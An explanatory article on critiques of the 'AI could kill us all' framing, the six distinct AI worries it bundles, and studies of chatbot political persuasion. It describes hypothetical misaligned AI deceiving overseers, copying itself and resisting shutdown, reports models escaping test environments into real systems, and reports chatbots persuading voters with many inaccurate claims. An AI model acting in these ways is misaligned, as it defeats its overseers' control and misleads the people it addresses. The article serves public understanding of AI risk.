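# Talk of AI extermination and what it may hide about democracy and human empathy

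## What is the extinction framing, and who objects to it?

The extinction framing presents the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as the possible death of all humans. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea in the 2000s and 2010s, the heads of leading AI companies endorsed it in 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 it was the best-known way of saying that AI is dangerous. Its critics include linguists, journalists, scholars of technology and other computer scientists. They agree that AI does harm, but they object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that kill no one, such as damage to democracy and to people's capacity to care about one another. Defenders reply that a threat to every human life ought to come first.

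### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years at Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

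Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly agreed. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. Axios printed both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", as ZMINA reported in *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), and said he was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself.

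Television covered the warning at once. Coxon went on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was now returning to help oversee its safety, wrote that "most people could die", which Semafor quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Some outsiders took the researchers' warning as a threat. Newport, a technology commentator, claimed in the title of his response that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people.

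People who followed the field already knew all this, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wondered why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. People in the field call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists several older estimates, including 10% to 20% from Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. These are judgements, not measured frequencies, and they do not all concern the same event. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Inside a lab, Axios explained, "10%" can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, but people outside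 heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

### How AI could come to kill everyone

The reasoning behind the numbers starts with superintelligence, a system better than people at almost any intellectual task. AI companies might reach it by handing AI research over to AI systems, with each generation building a more capable successor faster than humans can follow.

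Suppose the resulting system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, which can happen without any malice. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined a machine told to solve a mathematical problem that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Such a system could also deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere and resist being shut down, since it can't achieve its goals once switched off. If it succeeds, people lose control of it and die because they are in its way or because it uses up what they need to live.

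Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made part of this story seem less remote. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, he pointed to the OpenAI case. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) found this answer weak. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had left the model a route to the internet by mistake. They could have stopped it at any time had they been paying attention. On this account, the incident shows that a model went beyond the limits its makers had set, but it shows at least as clearly that the makers were careless. It has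 little bearing on whether a system that escaped permanently could kill eight billion people.

Sceptics object most to that last step. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile motive and a superior mind would lead to the death of the entire species. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a machine that killed everyone would first need a fully automated economy,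 from the mines to the chip factories. They think humans could notice the danger and intervene at each step towards such an economy. But someone would have to intervene, and Coxon's own argument, which Gizmodo thought subtler than the headlines, was that companies racing one another may end up with AI that nobody can control.

### What a frame does

In communication research, to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember (Entman, 1993, *Framing*). A frame can present a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American news in the Cold War, in which reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

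Coxon's warning fits Entman's scheme quite well. The problem is that everyone may die, the cause is a race between companies, and the moral judgement is that the companies are gambling with other people's lives. The remedy is less developed. A commentator for Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon appealed mainly to fellow researchers, asking them to call for different conditions, and did not tell the public what to do. Entman allows for this, since a frame need not include all four elements.

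The critics care more about what a frame leaves out. Entman illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22% did. The outcome was the same, but each description mentioned only part of it. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it has shaped what readers think, which critics of extinction talk sometimes overlook. Showing that the extinction framing crowds out other worries would require evidence from audiences, newsrooms or governments.

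### Extermination, extinction and existential risk

People often use "extinction", "extermination" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Extinction is the death of all humans, from any cause. Extermination requires an agent that does the killing, so an asteroid could cause extinction but not extermination. Specialists usually think in terms of existential risk, which is broader than both.

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined it as a risk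 that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he counted an inescapable dystopia as one form of that destruction.

| Outcome | Extermination? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence kills every human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An asteroid kills every human | No | Yes | Yes |
| A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow | No | No | Yes |
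| A worldwide tyranny that falls after ten years | No | No | No |

The two bottom rows matter most here. Inescapable tyranny is an existential risk as Bostrom and Ord define the term, but it is left out when someone shortens "existential risk" to "AI could kill us all". Tyranny that people eventually overthrow does not qualify under any of the terms. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could recover, though he insisted that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Readers who care about democracy may find it strange to draw the line there. It follows from ranking disasters by their effect on the whole future of the species rather than on the people living through them.

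Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a smaller complication that the top row leaves out, which is whether the definition should refer to the human species or to intelligent and sentient life more generally. If sentient machines outlived humanity and flourished, the broader definition might not count the loss of every human as an existential catastrophe, though this would have reassured few of the people alarmed by Hubinger's post.

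### From a philosopher's list to a public slogan

In 2002 Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that humans live in a computer simulation whose operators switch it off. In 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book about AI.

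The idea reached the general public in 2023. In March, Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

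In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" and asked governments to confront extinction as well. But the sentence that everybody signed and quoted mentioned only one danger of AI, extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply that appeared the next day, challenged this choice. It also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres. If they did not think so, it added, it was hard to see why the danger was as pressing as a pandemic then under way.

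In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus called the book the best attempt he had seen at explaining how AI could end humanity, but he still found the explanation unconvincing.

### The objection

Two weeks before the 2023 statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already responded to Hinton's first public warnings by asking people to look instead at risks that are "real and here now". In June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that it is absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at the same time.

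Richards and colleagues have the best response to that. They concede that extinction is possible and that some research on it is worthwhile, but they reject the phrase "global priority". They argue that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and that researchers, funders and the public can attend to only so many problems, so moving one danger to the top of the list moves others down. Any such ranking also unfairly favours extinction. If people multiply a danger's badness by its probability, and treat the end of humanity as infinitely bad, then extinction outranks every other problem however unlikely it is. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an eternity in hell is so terrible that it is rational to believe in God whatever the odds. Measures against extinction can also get in the way of other aims. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous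 system out of circulation, but might also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies to monopolise it.

Richards and colleagues therefore conclude that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, while "the converse is not true". They support the claim with reasoning and examples, not measurements. They also concede that work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics, or on detecting manipulation by them, would bring benefits now whatever its original motive, which softens the claim.

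Critics added to this case in September 2026. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), stressed that much of AI's harm comes from its unreliability rather than its intelligence. He retold a CNN report about an American military analyst who had used a chatbot to describe the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely reported parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes took off before officials found the mistake. A war between the United States and China could threaten the species, so an existing fault in AI could lead to mass death without any superintelligence. Ball objected to saying that AI had "gone rogue" because he thought it moved responsibility from the company to the machine, and he thought that alarm might also serve as marketing. Marcus charged that a decade of such warnings had made the leading AI companies richer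 and helped to concentrate power in their hands.

These critics disagree about the risk of extinction itself. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, reject it most firmly. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they call the threat "imagined" and contrast it with wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. They also argue that language models cannot reason, a claim that has held up poorly. By September 2026, Axios was reporting dramatic advances in what AI could do on its own in hacking and AI research. The harms they list do not depend on that claim. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, comes close to their position, though he says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. Marcus rejects extinction by 2030 and doubts the mechanism,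 but he told reporters in 2023 that his short-term worry was democracy (Taipei Times, 2023). In October 2026 he was still predicting that AI would cause deaths, as reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). Marcetic thinks the risk from superintelligence is worth investigating but finds the debate about it largely beside the point.

A critic who thinks AI cannot cause human extinction is making a forecast, and every advance in the technology makes that forecast harder to defend. Objecting only to the emphasis on extinction requires no such forecast. That objection depends on claims about people and institutions, which can be checked against existing evidence.

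The objection contains three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that the extinction framing merges distinct worries. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and a machine that escapes its makers are both called "doom", though they would need different precautions. The second is that the framing displaces some worries, so that voters, journalists, funders or governments do less about them than they otherwise would. Merging worries does not necessarily have this effect. The third is that people lose something of value as a result. This is true only if AI is weakening democracy or empathy and the missing attention would have made a difference. The critics say much more about democracy than about empathy. Deepfakes, disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power recur in their lists, while the closest Richards and colleagues come to discussing empathy is a passing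 mention of "breakdowns in our social fabric".

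## Which separate worries does it combine?

Someone who says that AI could destroy us may be thinking of escaped machines, engineered viruses, a dictator whom nobody can remove, or people slowly losing the ability to run their own affairs. Political scientists call such a phrase a condensation symbol. It packs many meanings and feelings into a few words, so people rally to it for different reasons.

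### How one phrase unites people who fear different things

In *Symbolism* (1934), the linguist Edward Sapir distinguished two kinds of symbol. People agree to use referential symbols as an economical way of pointing to things, and telegraph code is an almost pure example. Condensation symbols release emotion, and his pure example was an obsessive neurotic's washing ritual, which seems meaningless until a psychoanalyst interprets it. Most real symbols mix the two. A national flag identifies a country but also stirs feelings that the person saluting it could not fully list. Sapir thought these mixtures had "peculiar potency and even danger" because people mistake an emotional reaction for a plain reference to the facts.

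In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1973) applied the idea to public policy. One of his examples was the American dispute over antiballistic missiles, which were meant to shoot down incoming warheads. He suggested that some supporters may have wanted to be tough with enemies and others may have feared unemployment among aerospace workers, but they all talked about protection from foreign attack. Edelman expected this wherever an issue threatens many people and nobody can fully establish the facts. People then take their cues from one another, and he added that their response may be reasonable but often is not.

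AI meets both of Edelman's conditions. An official worried about biological weapons, a worker who expects to lose a job and a parent whose child confides in a chatbot could all have shared Coxon's posts without agreeing about superintelligence. But the phrase can also refer to a definite event, as Hubinger plainly meant it to when he wrote that AI could kill all humans. Edelman offered an interpretation without measurements, so the claim that much of the public hears something else remains a hypothesis.

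There is better evidence that speakers themselves combine worries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which Amodei explained that his range of 10% to 25% combines the risk that the model itself goes wrong with the risk that "people, organizations, nation states" do. A newspaper that prints only the number leaves out both causes.

### Six worries

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Its systemic risks include concentrated power, eroded public knowledge, mass unemployment and "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities they no longer use. Much of what people mean by "AI could destroy us" consists of six worries that span these categories.

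Talk of AI extermination combines the worry that a misaligned system will take over against its makers' wishes with the worry that people will use an obedient system for mass killing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites an experiment in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals explored whether drug-discovery software could help create poisons similar to the nerve agent VX.

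Humans could gradually lose control to AI without being attacked. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how this could happen. Firms hand decisions to AI to cut costs, and a firm that would rather keep people in charge has to do the same or lose to its competitors. If this happens across the economy, humans are left with little say. The economists Growiec and Prettner call the result an AI takeover and expect it to be irreversible, but they separate this route from the one in which a system fights people for energy and raw materials. The word "takeover" therefore covers two separate worries, one of which is that people will hand over control themselves.

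A few people could use AI to seize power only if it obeyed them. Democratic institutions can decay without anyone seizing power, as surveillance and manipulation weaken elections, courts and free debate. Human relationships can deteriorate even where elections work well, if people turn to machines for company and become less able or willing to care about one another.

| Worry | Who acts | Who is harmed | How fast | Reversible? | Evidence so far | Remedy |
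|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned system | The AI system | Everyone | Days to years | Probably not | Models have broken out of test environments; takeover is a forecast | Alignment research, containment, limits on development |
| Mass killing by people using AI | Terrorists or states | Thousands to billions | Days to months | Not for the dead; survivors may rebuild | Experiments with toxic molecules; the largest attacks are a forecast | Safeguards in models, control of dangerous materials, vaccines |
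| Gradual loss of human control | Many firms and governments, each delegating a little more | Eventually everyone | Years to decades | Harder with each step | Firms already delegate decisions; the end state is a forecast | Human authority over key decisions, agreements between competitors |
| Seizure of power by a few | Rulers, generals or company heads | Everyone outside the group | Days for a coup, otherwise years | Perhaps not, if AI replaces the people who could refuse orders | A few firms own much of the computing power; the seizure is a forecast | Competition law, divided command over AI, legislative oversight |
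| Decay of democratic institutions | Politicians, companies, propagandists | Citizens | Years | Often, with effort | Documented surveillance and deepfakes; the total effect is hard to isolate | Privacy and election law, independent courts and media |
| Decay of human relationships | Companies that design the products, and their users | Users and the people around them | Years, perhaps a generation | Unknown | Mostly short studies, some of which find benefits | Design rules, protection of children, longer studies |

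The evidence column will go out of date fastest. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, divided AI's risks into "observable" and "speculative" ones and urged governments to concentrate on the observable ones. He put job losses, bias and the concentration of power in the first group, citing four firms' control of 90% of computing power. He put misaligned superintelligence in the second and listed its current impact as "none observed". The escapes from test environments the following summer were nowhere near a takeover, but because of them that entry no longer holds. Ranking dangers by what people have already observed is also a problem for irreversible ones, because the first full observation comes too late to prevent the harm.

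The remedies column shows why it matters which worry someone has. If researchers solved alignment completely, every AI system would do exactly what its owner intends, and the worry about misaligned machines would disappear. But a ruler who wants to replace disobedient soldiers and civil servants would then have the ideal substitute. And a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for as many hours as possible might still be doing just what its makers intended.

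### Two people with the same p(doom)

An example with invented numbers makes the conflict clearer. Ada and Ben both report a p(doom) of 10%. Ada puts 9 percentage points on a misaligned system killing everyone and 1 on a permanent tyranny run by people. Ben puts 1 point on the misaligned system and 9 on the tyranny. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the points can be added.

Now a government considers three policies. The first would move all advanced AI development into a single guarded state project, halving the risk from misaligned systems but raising the risk of tyranny by half. The second would spread control of AI among many companies and public bodies, with the opposite effects. The third would send independent auditors into every laboratory to check how the systems behave and who can command them, cutting each risk by a fifth.

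| Invented policy | Ada's risk (machine + tyranny) | Ben's risk (machine + tyranny) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9 + 1 = 10% | 1 + 9 = 10% |
| Single state project | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6% | 0.5 + 13.5 = 14% |
| Divided control | 13.5 + 0.5 = 14% | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6% |
| Independent audits | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 + 7.2 = 8% |

Ada wants the single project, but Ben would fight it because he estimates that it would make the future more dangerous than doing nothing. They could agree on the audits, though each would consider them second best. Nobody could predict these positions from the figure they share. A reporter who wrote that both of them see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would be wrong about both, especially Ben, who expects humanity to survive in most of his bad futures.

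A third person, Cleo, agrees with Ben about everything but uses p(doom) to mean extinction only, so she reports 1%. She will look more optimistic than Ben, though they differ only in how they define the term. Real estimates also use different definitions. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) typically means the probability of extinction within this century, while the definition quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* covers every existentially catastrophic outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and warns against directly combining estimates that use different ones.

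P(doom) leaves out some worries. A tyranny that people eventually overthrow is not an existential catastrophe, so someone could believe that AI will almost certainly wreck democracy for a decade and still truthfully report a p(doom) of zero. A generation of lonelier people does not count either, unless the damage is permanent and drastic.

### Catastrophe by one blow or by many

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to bring these neglected harms back into existential risk. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, observes that writers on the subject usually imagine a single overwhelming event. Ord made this part of his definition, writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until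 a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, crash during the blackouts. After years of fabricated news, people don't know which announcements to believe. Governments are too busy with riots to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the earlier problems, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

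In Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, one superintelligence reaches into every important system, and each gain in resources makes it harder to stop. In her accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems do local damage, and damage in one area makes the next more fragile. She concludes that the decisive danger calls for central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and that the accumulative one calls for many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches, though Ben would want to know who runs the central part.

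One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but the world largely recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that recovery is impossible. Her scenario also relies on a very large trigger, so the social harms in it mostly prevent people from coping with a disaster that something else started. She accepts that the hypothesis still needs testing with computer simulations.

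*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes a more modest claim, that AI already acts as an existential risk factor, without any superintelligence, by changing who has power over whom and by damaging the information people rely on. A risk factor, a term the paper takes from Ord, is a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the standard example, because it might not end humanity but could push governments towards using nuclear weapons or building something worse.

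If American and Chinese leaders believe they are in an AI race, they may skip safety precautions, invest in autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers, even if that belief is mistaken. Companies have also gained power over states. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site while the government was trying to make platforms pay for journalism. Surveillance gives states more power over their own citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace plausible causal paths from such changes to catastrophe, but they do not estimate how much each change raises the risk, which could be very little.

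Both accounts give critics of extinction talk a way to join the discussion, since anyone who cares about human survival now has a reason to care about deepfakes and surveillance. But on these accounts, the decay of democracy matters because it might help to end civilisation. Neither includes the separate complaint that people are wronged when they lose their say in how they are governed, whether or not a collapse follows.

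### Where people actually disagree

If the worries are distinct, people should argue about them in different ways. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked into this in *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised the following September. They used several language models to analyse what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running series of interviews with scientists and technologists. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the chain of reasoning behind each one, typically about five premises long. Each premise was one of five types: a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgement. About three quarters of the arguments had unstated premises, which the models filled in.

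The researchers then paired each optimist's conclusion with each pessimist's and looked for where their reasoning first diverged. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. This pattern was typical of the debate on existential risk. Causal beliefs accounted for 40% of the basic disagreements and forecasts for 26%, both well above their share of the premises, and value judgements for only 11%.

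In the debate about AI and human relationships, the two sides were often making claims about different things. Only a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other directly, compared with 82% for existential risk, and value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, said they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest her measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the good she was trying to measure.

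Koçak and colleagues had few conclusions about relationships, 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic, and the larger role of values and definitions there was not statistically significant. Their speakers were guests on one podcast, not a sample of the public, and the three debates they examined closely did not include democracy (the third was employment). Still, the result suggests a practical reason to keep the worries separate. Better evidence about how AI systems behave could change the minds of LeCun or Yampolskiy, but it would do little to change those of Kuyda and Huberman, who would first have to settle what they want from a relationship.

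### "Existential" in the philosopher's sense

Huberman's doubt belongs to an older meaning of "existential", which concerns what makes a life a human one. *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a Scientific American essay by a scholar at the Applied Ethics Center of UMass Boston, uses the word in that sense. It argues that people make judgements every day, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, and are likely to get worse at making them as they make fewer. People also value chance encounters with places and other people, which recommendation algorithms replace with prediction. Students learn to think by writing, and chatbots can write for them. The essay concludes that the species would survive these losses, but human life would be poorer.

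The 2023 essay dismisses catastrophe partly on the ground that AI can only carry out specific tasks and is far from being able to plan. AI agents have since made that claim outdated. The argument about human abilities doesn't depend on it, and if anything gets stronger as AI improves, because people have more reason to hand decisions to a system that decides well. But the essay gives no measurements of lost judgement, and some of the losses it describes may be a fair trade, as with long division by hand, which few people miss.

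### The case for compression

Putting all this into one sentence helps it spread. Coxon's warning went round the world overnight, and a seven-column table would not have. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why vivid catastrophes have this advantage. A catastrophe gives people an event to picture. Slow harm often has no such event, its causes are hard to untangle, and researchers must decide what to measure and for how long. If someone grows more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be causing the isolation, the person may be using it because they were already isolated, or both. The paper concludes that safety work tends to underestimate harms of this kind. Given the same facts, a campaigner could instead use the danger people can picture to win attention for AI as a whole.

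The worries may also share causes, in which case a single warning could cover several of them. A race between companies gives each a reason to release systems before testing them properly, to automate decisions that people used to make, and to design chatbots that users find hard to stop using. The winner may also gain a great deal of power. Slowing the race could therefore ease most of the six worries at once, and so could independent audits.

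Whether Ada and Ben agree depends on the remedy. Both could sign a statement asking governments to treat AI as a global priority, and both could vote for auditors, but they would disagree about the single state project.

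## How could AI weaken democracy while everyone survives?

Democratic decline means the weakening of fair elections, free debate, courts and other checks on rulers, often by small and legal steps. It can happen without anyone dying, and it began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates the world's democracies every year, called its 2025 report *25 Years of Autocratization* and counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Any harm from AI would add to a decline that already has other causes. AI could sway voters and flood public debate, help a small group seize power, make governments less dependent on their citizens, or wear down courts, public offices and the press. Researchers have run large experiments on persuasion, but most of the other effects are forecasts.

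### How well chatbots persuade

Election campaigns change few minds. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In December 2025, two teams reported in *Science* and *Nature* that a short conversation with a chatbot can have a considerably larger effect.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points relative to a control group.

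In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, although many people had worried that AI would tailor its arguments to each voter's weak spots. Supplying more facts worked much better. A model told to supply plenty of facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points or so. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would change a person's mind, and used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. The small model then persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Rules that cover only the largest companies would therefore miss a good deal of persuasive AI.

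Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for more information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because it made only slightly more false claims than before. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones.

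In a *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. According to *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* in Scientific American, the largest shift was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. The shift may have been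 larger there because few Massachusetts voters had probably thought much about psychedelics, while Americans had had nine years to form opinions of Trump.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than they did. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People's sense that their partner had lied to them had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

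| Experiment | People whom the AI tried to persuade | Shift straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policy issues | 76,977, including controls | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues (2025), presidential candidates in the United States | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris or 1.5 towards Trump, among opposing voters | About a third after a month |
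| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policy issues | 2,782 re-surveyed | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

These are large effects by the standards of political science, but they fade. Participants in the British experiments were paid, but a campaign would have to persuade voters to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a machine. Results also differ on how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from it, whereas Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, also found that a chatbot changed fewer minds when researchers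 had warned people that its training data favoured the other party.

### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

AI mostly didn't disrupt the elections of 2024, though many commentators had expected it to. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

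American campaigns have used far more AI since then. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 and that groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed 90% of the adverts. Estimates of the total vary by source and date. Two months before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, had identified at least 164 such adverts. In October, Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Candidates also used AI for more routine work. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over the websites, posts and emails of 12,977 candidates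 for American office. They found that detectable AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, and that challengers' campaigns produced more of it than incumbents' did.

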